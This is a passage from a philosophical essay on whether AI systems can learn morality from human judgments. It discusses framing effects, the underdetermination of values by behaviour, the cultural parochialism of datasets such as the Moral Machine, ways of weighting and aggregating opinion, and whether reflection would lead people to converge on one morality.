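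Which theory involves fewer mistakes depends on how many people read each wording. The first theory involves 90 mistakes and the second 110, but if 200 people had read the second wording and answered in the same proportions, each theory would involve 150. If 300 had read it, the first would involve 210 and the second 190. A researcher who preferred the theory with fewer mistakes could therefore reverse the conclusion by giving the second wording to more people. Assuming that most people answer correctly under every wording doesn't help either, because it rules out both theories.

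The counts do not even show how many people the wording affects. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, would subtract 40 from 70 and conclude that a person's judgment has a 30 percent chance of depending on the wording. This is correct if nobody moves in the opposite direction. But 60 people in every hundred might switch from "permissible" to "impermissible" when they read the second wording instead of the first, while 30 switch the other way. The totals would be the same, but the wording would affect 90 people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for this kind of reason that researchers need to give the same people both versions. That would show who switches. If the act is either permissible or not, everyone who switches must have been wrong once, but we still would not know which time.

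### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's values from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, p, contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, and turns a reward function into a policy, a choice of action for every situation. An observer who knows the person's policy, π, must find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

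Every possible reward function R passes this test, because there is a planner that produces π whatever R is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot narrow down the possibilities.

The usual remedy when many hypotheses fit the evidence is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Suppose Dan misses his train most mornings. We would naturally say that he wants to catch it but underestimates how long it takes to get ready. There are also some absurd explanations:

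- Dan values nothing, and his planner simply produces his routine.
- He values doing exactly what he does at each moment, and he always succeeds.
- He values doing anything other than what he does, and he always makes the worst available choice.

A program for any of these needs little more than a description of Dan's behaviour. No explanation that fits can be much simpler than that description, because applying its planner to its reward function produces his behaviour. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. The sensible one also has to specify how badly Dan underestimates the time, and on which occasions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such details make realistic accounts of human bias considerably more complex than the absurd ones.

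Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour cannot even settle whether they want something or its opposite. If the correct planner p and reward function R produce the behaviour π, we can define a reversed planner, −p, that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed planner with the reversed reward function produces the same behaviour, and describing the reversal takes only a few extra symbols. On this account, Dan wants to miss his train and sometimes catches it because he plans against his own wants.

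Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions.

### From choices to moral verdicts

The proof also works for moral judgments if we replace the reward function with a moral theory and the planner with whatever process turns that theory into a person's verdicts. Any theory fits any set of verdicts, given a suitable account of how people go wrong. For example, people's verdicts would fit the theory that cruelty is right and kindness wrong if everyone consistently reported the opposite of what that theory implies.

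Moral functionalists have a good answer to this extreme case. If the meaning of "right" comes from how people use it, it cannot mean "wrong" when they regularly apply it to kindness and use it to recommend kindness. More generally, nobody can interpret what people say on any subject without assuming that they mostly say what they think, although this is still an assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Neither point settles the example of the two wordings, because whichever theory about that act was true, people could be speaking sincerely and using "permissible" correctly nearly all the time.

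Explicit judgments have another advantage over choices. People say things like "I wasn't thinking" and "You only believe that because he's your brother", which is evidence about which judgments they regard as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann would reply that such remarks are more behaviour to explain. They also cite research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. That is a reason for caution, but a learner that already assumes people are mostly sincere can learn something from the remarks.

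The most important difference is that a reward function is hidden behind a person's present behaviour, whereas a mistaken verdict, by the standard of mature folk morality, is one that people would withdraw in the course of debate and critical reflection. A learner that could watch the whole process would not have to infer anything hidden. But propaganda and exhaustion also make people withdraw verdicts, and they don't count as critical reflection. The definition therefore depends on a normative assumption about what good reflection involves, and people disagree about that.

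Luca Rivelli argues for a similar limit on data-driven ethics in a paper for IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). Rivelli calls it the "Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle", after machine-learning theorems showing that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The editors summarize the principle as the "irreducible role of human normative choices" in any ethics that a machine learns from data. The earlier calculation with 300 verdicts illustrates one such limit, since the data leave open the status of acts that nobody has judged. The two wordings show that the data can also leave open the status of an act that people have judged.

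A moral functionalist can accept Rivelli's conclusion, since moral functionalism doesn't require that verdicts alone show how they should be interpreted. But the standards for discarding verdicts must belong to folk morality, or to the mature folk morality it would become. Otherwise the result will partly reflect the views of whoever chose the standards.

### Four ways to filter judgments

A filter for considered judgments, in Rawls's sense, does well on this test. People already discount what someone says in a rage, or about a dispute in which they have money at stake. But the large datasets don't record what state the annotators were in, and the filter may not remove the effects of order and wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.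 These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others. Thinking longer made them less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same, but order and wording affected them as much as the other participants.

A minute and a half is not much time to reflect, and these participants did not see both wordings of the same case. People who saw both would probably feel they had to give the same answer. As Demaree-Cotton observes, someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to thinking so when they hear the story in a Scottish accent. The principle that wording makes no moral difference is surely part of folk morality. It implies that one of two conflicting answers must be given up, but not which one. The reasons people gave for keeping one answer would be useful evidence.

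Agreement among annotators is easier to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to remove contested items from ETHICS. People treat disagreement as a reason for doubt, but few think that a majority makes an act right, so the idea that agreement is a test of truth comes mainly from outside folk morality. A majority can also depend on the wording. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original 1981 version of the choice between a certain rescue and a gamble, 72 percent preferred the certain option when the description mentioned lives saved, and 78 percent preferred the gamble when it mentioned deaths. A filter that required 70 percent agreement would accept both answers. Requiring 95 percent would exclude them, along with most of the cases on which moral theories disagree.

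A filter for stability would have much the same drawback. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, keeping only comparisons on which people were at least 95 percent stable would have kept the three that everyone agreed about and removed the three that divided them. Since people were somewhat less stable when they took longer, the filter might also discard some of the answers they had thought about most. It could keep a very stable prejudice and discard the judgments of someone who changed their mind after hearing a good argument. Folk morality contains something like this filter, because we expect people not to change their judgment of the same case from one day to the next without a reason. Applying that standard requires knowing whether they had a reason, and Keswani and colleagues accordingly recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

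Evolutionary debunkers would remove moral judgments because of where they came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates their argument with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that they were given the pill should stop trusting the belief, even though it might be true. Debunkers say that natural selection likewise shaped our values regardless of whether they were correct. Some apply this argument to all moral beliefs, and others only to certain ones, such as beliefs about retribution or the special importance of our species.

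This way of cleaning data is not neutral. Joshua Greene, for instance, argues that our consequentialist values, which concern the results of acts, are better justified than our deontological ones, which concern duties and prohibitions. A learner that applied this argument would probably treat the widespread objection to pushing the hiker as a mistake. Doing so would favor utilitarians over their critics.

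Moral functionalism also weakens the usual debunking argument, which assumes that moral truth is independent of our attitudes. If folk morality determines what "right" refers to, evolution did more than distort our view of the standard, because it helped create it. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette, which nobody could debunk by showing that it comes from people's attitudes. But they also show how debunking could matter. Suppose people believe that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if they reflected with full information, including how the belief evolved. On a theory that identifies moral truth with the outcome of such reflection, the facts about evolution are evidence against the belief.

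For mature folk morality, this means a debunking argument should remove a judgment only if people would find the argument convincing on reflection. People already make simple arguments of this kind in everyday remarks like "You only think that because of how you were brought up". The biology comes from outside folk morality, but wide reflective equilibrium allows people to take scientific theories into account. A learner would have to predict how people would respond to debunking arguments. Dale and Saad doubt that it could learn this from examples, because experts respond in conflicting ways. They think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little. An AI that learned to reject the preference for our own species as a product of tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

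## Whose judgments make up folk morality?

Suppose researchers could remove every mistake from a collection of moral judgments. What remained would still be the morality of the people who made them. Moral functionalism defines "right" by a theory that ordinary people, the folk, are supposed to share, and Robinson asks "Which 'Folk'?" The definition works only if "the folk speak as one" on the points that matter to philosophers. If they don't, a machine trained on the judgments of one part of humanity may learn only that part's theory, and its designers may mistake this for what "right" means. This is the parochialism objection. (A broader version holds that moral functionalism ties moral concepts too closely to human beings in general.)

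Robinson says that philosophers who disagree about a case can consult ordinary speakers, such as the passengers on a Melbourne tram or the Bondi bus. But the passengers may disagree too, and even if they all agreed, the survey would cover only Australians.

### Who supplied the verdicts

The text datasets have the same limitation. Delphi's creators acknowledge that the judgments in the Norm Bank come mainly from educated white Americans. ETHICS and Scruples include votes from an English-language Reddit forum, and researchers know little about who votes there. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses newer verdicts from the same forum, which has over 22 million subscribers. Only a limited subset of commenters had stated their age or gender, and Russo and colleagues estimated age, gender and politics from the other forums where each person had posted. This method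 counts anyone who posts mostly in forums popular with young men as a young man. It may describe the commenters fairly well as a group, but not individually. Even with accurate estimates, the sample includes only people who chose to judge strangers' quarrels in their spare time.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect moral judgments from the whole world is a website about self-driving cars, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed and it was going to kill one of two groups, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, and the dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and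 territories made 39.61 million decisions.

Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Awad and colleagues found that the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for people over pets and a strong preference for sparing women.

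These differences mostly concern how much a consideration counts, not whether it counts. That helps the moral functionalist only a little, because people who accept the same clauses but weight them differently can reach opposite verdicts. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, someone who gives youth a lot of weight may save the child, while someone who gives it only a little may save the two elderly people.

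Reflection might correct some of the variation. People in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, and Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may influence moral preferences. They also report that a German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. The ruling shows how far a considered rule can differ from a poll, though the commission hardly represents mature folk morality. The poll's design may have widened the gap, since visitors had to choose one group and could not answer that age or status should make no difference.

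The sample was also self-selected. Most users had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s, and only 27 percent of those who gave their details were women. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the US population by sex, age, income and education, the direction and order of every preference but one stayed the same. This is reassuring about the United States, but less so about countries where the people who find and play an internet game that began in English may differ from their neighbours in ways those four categories don't capture.

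### Trolley cases in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people answered three traditional trolley cases on the same website. In each, sacrificing one person saves five. Switch involves diverting the trolley toward the one person, and Footbridge involves pushing someone into its path. In Loop, the trolley is also diverted toward one person, but the five are saved only because that person's body stops it. On average across countries, 81 percent of people would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

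The levels varied widely, and people were more willing to sacrifice one person in societies where it is easy to make new friends. Across the 23 countries with data on this, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch. Awad and colleagues point out that people who endorse the sacrifice strike others as less trustworthy, which matters more where a lost friend is hard to replace. If they are right, some of the variation may reflect differences in what people are willing to say, though they add that social pressure may also change what people think.

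Nearly everyone in these studies had an internet connection, and about a third of the trolley sample were young, college-educated men. Research in small-scale societies suggests that more basic features of moral judgment vary too. Most people think that harming someone by accident is less bad than doing it on purpose, but Awad and colleagues note that the importance of this distinction varies, and that in some small-scale societies it disappears. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones in 2016 and found large differences of this sort. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that people playing economic games in 15 small-scale societies did not act purely out of self-interest, though what they treated as fair differed from place to place. These differences are harder to dismiss than disagreements about trolleys, because intention and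 fairness are central to folk morality as Western philosophers describe it.

### Choosing the weights

A learner that combines judgments from different groups has to give each group some weight. Suppose 80 percent of a sample belongs to group A and 20 percent to group B, and 60 percent of A but only 20 percent of B call an act wrong. If each person counts equally, the share calling it wrong is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent, so the majority label is "wrong". If the two groups count equally, the share is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent, and the label is "not wrong".

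More generally, if A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the share is 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w), which is more than half only if w is above 0.75. The verdicts don't determine what w should be. Counting each person equally expresses a view about equality, and it lets a large group outvote a small one on matters that may concern the small one most. Giving groups equal weight protects minorities, but it makes some people's judgments count for more than others' and requires someone to decide what counts as a group. In the Moral Machine data, the largest national sample had 448,125 people and the smallest had 101. If every person counts equally, the largest sample has over 4,000 times as much influence as the smallest.

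Kierans and colleagues list aggregation across populations among the open questions about predicting human judgments, and call these questions methodological. That is fair if the aim is only prediction, because a researcher can name a population and predict what it will say. But if "right" gets its meaning from the theory that the data reveal, choosing the population partly determines what is right. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) makes a related point about politics, observing that researchers often compare models with the distribution of human opinion, but that nobody has argued that this distribution is neutral.

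Jackson could reply that the weights affect only the starting point. If groups A and B would agree after enough debate, it doesn't matter how many of each were in the original sample. This is a good reply if they really would agree. In the meantime, a system trained on the pooled labels learns that the act is wrong, and the pooled labels don't show that four-fifths of group B disagree.

### Matching the spread of opinion

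A model could learn the whole spread of opinion instead of a single label. Russo and colleagues tested ten language models on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They first had a model reword every dilemma, since the tested models had probably trained on posts from the forum. They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the shares of model and human answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

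The best individual models were off by an average of 25 percentage points, and a panel that combined several models was off by 22. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas, GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable". Most of this error is not due to chance, since two random samples of 32 from an evenly divided population would differ by only about 10 points on average. Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders did not help.

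The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values accounted for 82 percent of the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common accounted for 35 percent. Autonomy alone made up 22 percent of the models' mentions and under 6 percent of people's. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people tend to raise on each topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64 percent. The models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to substitute models for human respondents, since a theory recovered from their answers could give far more weight to autonomy, and far less to other values, than the one people hold.

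Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked instead whether a single answer can represent many views. They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions about values and politics. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped participants by their votes, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated an answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Individual models covered between 35 and 41 percent of viewpoints on average, and the best answers from all eight together covered 69 percent.

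An answer's score also depends on how the viewpoints are weighted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, including support for stricter laws, which 61 percent of participants held. An answer that covered only this view and a compromise held by 5 percent would score 0.33 if every viewpoint counted equally, but 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its number of supporters.

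A model could score well on coverage by listing every opinion it could generate, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also measuring validity, the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people support or consider defensible. The paper adds that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and what researchers did when those judges disagreed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints after a user reveals their own.

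None of these tests shows that a model has found a theory, because a model can record people's disagreements accurately without finding a theory that settles them. For moral functionalism, such a record is useful mainly because it describes what people would have to debate.

### Is "moral" a shared category?

Anyone collecting people's moral judgments must first decide which judgments are moral. Much of Delphi's training data concerns manners, such as whether it is rude to run a blender at 5am. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children distinguish morality from convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, Turiel's team described a misdeed, such as pushing a child off a swing or wearing pajamas to school, and asked children why it was wrong and whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed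 it, or if it happened at another school or another time. Most children could make the distinction by their fourth birthday. They said that pushing was wrong even if the principal allowed it, because it hurt someone, but that wearing pajamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel concluded that morality concerns harm, justice and rights.

If children everywhere draw this line in the same place, researchers could use it to decide which rules belong to folk morality. Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged that premise in 1987 with a study of orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in Chicago. The Indian participants considered it a serious moral offence for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, or for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. The American participants saw nothing wrong with either.

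Turiel and colleagues replied that the two groups differed about facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation, and that fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her husband's spirit. On this reading, both groups accept that harming others is wrong but disagree about what causes harm. A list of verdicts would contain "a widow should not eat fish" but not the shared principle. To recover that principle, researchers would also have to record people's factual beliefs.

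Jonathan Haidt and colleagues then presented participants with offences that harmed nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, a poorer city in northern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat these acts as moral offences. The difference between richer and poorer people within each city was larger than the difference between cities. A sample of educated Americans could therefore misrepresent even other Americans in the same city.

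Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, doubts that anyone has shown where the boundary between moral and other rules lies. From the 1950s, philosophers spent decades trying to say what makes a rule moral rather than, say, religious or aesthetic. They proposed that moral rules apply to everyone alike, override other rules, or serve everyone's good, but agreed on none of these. One test case was a largely self-interested code of conduct that the philosopher John Ladd attributed to the Navajo. Depending on the definition, this was either an unusual morality or evidence that some societies have none. Haidt has accused liberal psychologists of drawing the boundary too narrowly, since many cultures care deeply about rules for food, dress and forms of address. Stich answers that the dispute is about whether these rules are moral, since nobody denies that they exist or that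 people care about them.

Turiel's defenders could say that psychologists discovered the boundary, much as chemists discovered what water is. That would be true only if the features in Turiel's test reliably occurred together. They usually do for playground offences, but two studies that asked about acts such as whipping, slavery and wife beating found large departures from the pattern. Stich considers these results a major challenge, though other researchers dispute the studies' methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question open. The philosopher Edouard Machery goes further, holding that all societies have norms but that setting some of them apart as moral is a historical invention of particular cultures.

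For a moral functionalist, it would be enough if every society had words with roughly the roles of "right" and "wrong", even if some had no word for "moral". But the functionalist defines these words by replacing moral words with variables and leaving other words alone, which requires knowing which words are moral. A word for ritual impurity, for example, could be a moral word, or it could describe something that tends to make acts wrong. Robinson compares this to translating the titles of a foreign society's two most important officials. One anthropologist calls them the king and the prime minister, another calls them the high priest and the king, and there may be no fact that settles who is right.

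### Is there a common core?

The usual reply to parochialism is that people everywhere share a core of moral beliefs, which determines what they are talking about. On this view, disagreements lie outside the core and arise because at least some people have misapplied it or got the facts wrong. There is good evidence for a core of some kind. In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and deferring to superiors. All but one of the judgments they found were favourable.

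A core like this makes it very unlikely that two societies have exchanged the words for good and bad. It is much less useful for determining which acts are right, because the valued behaviours conflict. An official who gives a job to a cousin helps a relative but doesn't treat the applicants fairly. Two societies could value both helping relatives and treating people fairly, yet disagree about every such appointment.

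Beliefs about killing have the same limitation. According to Awad and colleagues, every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide, but cultures disagree about which. "Some killing is wrong" is true on almost any moral theory. In the toy folk morality described earlier, it would be true on both the happiness set and the rules set, even though they differ on killing a bystander to save five.

The trolley results are more specific, but they also leave a lot open. Three cases with two possible verdicts each allow eight patterns of majority opinion. If more people accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge, four remain: a majority may accept it in all three cases, in Switch and Loop, only in Switch, or in none. The shared order doesn't settle Footbridge, where average acceptance is close to 50 percent and countries vary so much that majorities in some must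 disagree with majorities in others.

Jackson says that people largely agree on general principles "broadly stated". Robinson doubts that this shows they share moral concepts, since people who apply the same principle very differently may not understand it in the same way. What people agree on is probably enough to identify "right" as a moral word and to settle many everyday cases, but it isn't enough to give "right" a definite meaning where moral theories disagree, unless reflection would lead them to agree on much more.

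### Learning the values of one community

Some researchers would have AI learn the values of whatever community it works in, rather than seek a universal theory. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, compare this to a child growing up in a particular culture. They tested the idea with a cooking game in which 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States earned points by delivering onion soup. Each player shared a kitchen with a computer-controlled cook that had to walk much further for onions. Players could pass onions to the cook, but this left them less time for their own soups.

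In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and white participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what each group found rewarding, and the system trained on Latino participants assigned a higher value to sharing. It also applied what it had learned to kitchens with new layouts.

The experiment shows that a machine can pick up a difference in average behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the machine learned a culture's values. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing, so knowing someone's group does little to predict how generous they will be. Receiving help also changed people's behaviour quickly. In the second round, half the participants played alongside a computer-controlled cook who gave them onions, and they shared considerably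 more in the next round. Their generosity may therefore have as much to do with the situation as with upbringing.

The proposal resembles Jackson's fallback position, which is that if people would not all converge, we should speak of what is right for a particular moral community. But Jackson counts people as members of the same moral community if reflection would lead them all from present folk morality to the same mature one. Neighbours might therefore belong to different communities, even if each shares one with people on the other side of the world. Robinson adds that the more questions reflection leaves unresolved, the smaller and more numerous these communities will be. An AI that learns what is customary in its surroundings would learn to approve of beating children in a town where most parents do it, but it would not thereby have learned what is right for any community in Jackson's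 sense.

A person can adapt to local custom without adopting all the local values. Someone who believes it is wrong to offend their hosts without good reason will eat with the right hand in India once they learn that many people there dislike eating with the left. The same principle therefore leads to different verdicts in different places, and a system that learned only the verdicts could not tell this variation from a real difference in moral outlook.

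## Is there reason to expect that reflection would lead people to one morality?

The moral claims that people everywhere already accept are too general to settle the cases that divide moral theories, so moral functionalism needs reflection to produce further agreement. Jackson expects reflection to lead everyone to a single mature folk morality, and he thinks this expectation is part of folk morality. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson says that people have "some kind of commitment" to the idea that enough reflection can resolve moral disagreements, and that this is why they bother to argue.

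Jackson admits that the expectation that reflection would lead people to one morality could be part of folk morality and still be false. In that case, different groups would end up with different mature moralities, and his account of rightness would apply only to rightness for one moral community or another. "Right" would still have a meaning for each community, but not the same meaning for all of them.

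In 2023, Jackson and Pettit gave two answers to the question of how people who disagree so much could share moral meanings. The optimistic answer is that once philosophers have finished the work, one theory will fit people's considered intuitions, and there will be very substantial agreement on the clauses that matter. The pessimistic answer is that this is a vain hope and reflection will leave several theories. They accept that the pessimistic answer has a significant drawback, because it makes some apparent disagreements merely verbal. They count disagreements about abortion, mercy killing and future generations among the most important that people have. These are also among the disagreements most likely to survive reflection, so they could be among those that are merely verbal.

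### What counts as critical reflection

Two people might both promise to accept whatever critical reflection supports, but agree on very little beyond that phrase. One might mean testing every intuition against simple principles and dropping those that don't fit, while the other might mean imagining each case as vividly as possible and trusting the response. Robinson argues that a shared commitment of this kind gives us no reason to say that people have the same moral concepts.

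Jackson says that critical reflection is "by definition, what any theory should be subjected to". This definition makes critical reflection hard to object to, but doesn't specify who should reflect, in what state of mind, or by what methods. It also doesn't specify whether principles should correct verdicts or the reverse. Robinson notes that a general principle that merely summarizes our verdicts on particular cases has no authority to overturn one of them, unless we have some independent reason to believe the principle. Logic won't settle which to revise, because when a valid argument leads from plausible premises to a shocking conclusion, we can either accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

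Robinson also raises the possibility of a "bogus" mature morality, one that people would reach but that has no special claim to be correct. This could happen in at least two ways. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) points out that a religion can spread because it opposes birth control, while a creed that demands celibacy of all its followers will probably die out. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Richard Ngo sees no principled reason why people should be able to complete ethics, except by raising future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way. Either process could end in unanimity, and the people at the end of it might be sure that morality had improved, because they would judge the past by the standards the process had given them. For the same reason, Jackson and Pettit's remark that "surely we are improving" is not much evidence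 that we are approaching a genuine mature morality.

If a bogus consensus is possible, what matters is how folk morality should develop, not just how it would. Robinson concludes that moral functionalists need standards that distinguish genuine maturity from the bogus kind. They also need to show that ordinary people are committed to those standards firmly enough for the resulting morality to override their current moral convictions.

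The first requirement threatens to make the definition circular. If "should" is a moral word here, its meaning depends on the mature morality that the standards are supposed to identify. Jackson could avoid this by relying on standards that aren't moral, such as being consistent, getting the facts right, and not changing people's minds with drugs or threats. Nearly everyone accepts these, and they rule out the crudest kinds of bogus consensus. But they don't settle how much weight to give a theory's simplicity when the theory conflicts with an intuition people can't shake.

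Robinson illustrates the second problem with an author who writes in the preface that some claims in the book are surely false. The author still stands by each claim, and can't excuse a false one by saying "it was always my intention to tell the truth". Likewise, someone may expect reflection to change some of their moral views and still mean exactly what they now say about euthanasia. The comparison shows that being willing to reflect isn't enough to make the meaning of someone's words depend on what they would later conclude. But people who change their minds about a moral question usually say that they used to be wrong, not that they used to mean something else. This suggests that they were trying to describe something beyond their opinions at the time, as Jackson supposes, though what they were trying to describe might not be the outcome of reflection.

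### Which community do people belong to now?

If reflection would produce several moral communities, we need to know what people mean by "right" today. Robinson argues that neither available answer is attractive. Suppose Ann thinks euthanasia is always wrong because human life is sacrosanct, and Ben thinks it is often right because people's autonomy and the relief of their suffering matter more.

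Perhaps Ann and Ben each already belong to a definite community, the one they would join after enough reflection, and each uses "right" with that community's meaning. If they belong to the same community, they really disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken about what it would conclude. Otherwise they mean different things by "right", and both may be correct. But nobody knows what the communities would be or who would join which, so nobody, including Ann and Ben, can tell whether they disagree.

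Jackson and Pettit would answer that on any theory of moral language, we have to investigate whether two people mean the same thing. That is true, but the investigation is normally possible, since a lexicographer can compare how the two people use a word. On their theory, the answer depends on facts about debates that may never take place.

Alternatively, nothing settles which community Ann and Ben belong to. One might then say that their present judgments determine what they mean, but in that case mature folk morality plays no part in determining it. Or one might say that their words are vague on any matter where the possible communities would differ. Robinson objects that these matters are likely to include the ones on which people now disagree most deeply. If so, Ann's claim that euthanasia is always wrong is neither true nor false.

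Robinson doesn't need to show that reflection would fail to produce agreement. If there is even a small chance that it would, moral functionalism implies that there is a small chance that Ann and Ben aren't disagreeing, which is hard to believe of two people who would vote on opposite sides of the same law. (Whether people with different moral theories could still disagree in some other sense depends on how moral words get their reference.)

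The problem grows with the number of questions that reflection leaves open. Suppose it settles everything except five yes-or-no questions, such as whether euthanasia is ever permissible and whether one may kill one person to save five. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers, and on Jackson's definition, people who hold different combinations belong to different moral communities. The table gives the chance that two people chosen at random would belong to the same community, assuming that people's answers to one question are independent of their answers to the others.

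| Questions left open | Most communities possible | Chance of sharing one if opinion on each question splits 50–50 | Chance if it splits 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 37% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 14% |

Even if nine people in ten agreed on each of the five questions, most pairs of people would belong to different communities if the answers were independent. In practice the answers would probably be related, since someone who accepts utilitarianism has an answer to many such questions at once. If everyone ended up as either a utilitarian or a Kantian, there would be only two communities, however many questions divided them. Robinson therefore suggests that Jackson's optimism makes most sense if a few general rules can settle all moral issues. The more the particularists are right, the more questions people will have to answer one at a time, and the more ways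 they could end up disagreeing.

### Why the route might matter

The idea that each person already belongs to a definite community assumes that the person's reflection would end in one place. Center on Long-Term Risk doubts this, because how someone responds to an argument depends on what they already believe, and the first and last arguments they hear may influence them more than the rest. A person might therefore reach one stable moral outlook by studying philosophy and a different one by studying biology or international relations. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a forum comment from 2013, adds that a person might never settle, but keep moving among several outlooks as they revisit arguments.

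Suppose someone finds it plausible that one must never kill one person to save five, and also that one may divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. These can't both be true. If they consider the principle first, they may come to rely on it in many other cases, and giving it up when they hear about the trolley would mean rethinking all of those. If they start with the trolley, they may never accept the principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which such cases are presented affects even philosophers' first answers, but we don't know whether the effect would last through years of argument.

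An ideal thinker could try to cancel out such effects by going through the arguments in every possible order. This works if all the orders lead to the same view. If they don't, the thinker needs a further standard for choosing among the results or combining them.

Letting people choose their own standard for reflection leads to an infinite regress, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out. A person's views about how to reflect can be as confused as their views about euthanasia, so presumably they should reflect on those too, which raises the question of how they should do that. The Center also observes that without some limit on what counts as an improvement, every moral view can be reached by some procedure, namely the instruction to adopt that view. Ngo likewise holds in *Arguments for moral indefinability* that there is no canonical idealized version of a person. In any case, Ngo adds,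 appealing to our idealized selves "passes the buck" to them, and they might conclude that no precise and complete moral theory is acceptable.

Ngo suspects this mainly because moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in familiar situations, and there is no reason to expect them to give consistent answers to very unfamiliar questions. Most people think that killing children is terrible but that choosing not to have any is fine. Many also think that human extinction would be terrible, whether it happened because people died or because nobody was born. It is hard to find a principle that respects all of these judgments. There may be many ways to adjust them, and ordinary moral thinking may give us no good reason to prefer one to another. Two people could then make different adjustments without either making a mistake. If Ngo is right, we should expect the least convergence on large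 and novel questions, and much more on everyday ones.

These arguments affect which of Robinson's two answers applies. If the order in which Ann hears the arguments would determine which of two communities she joins, she doesn't yet belong to either. Unless the definition of mature folk morality specifies the right order, her words are indeterminate wherever the two communities would disagree.

### Simulated reflection

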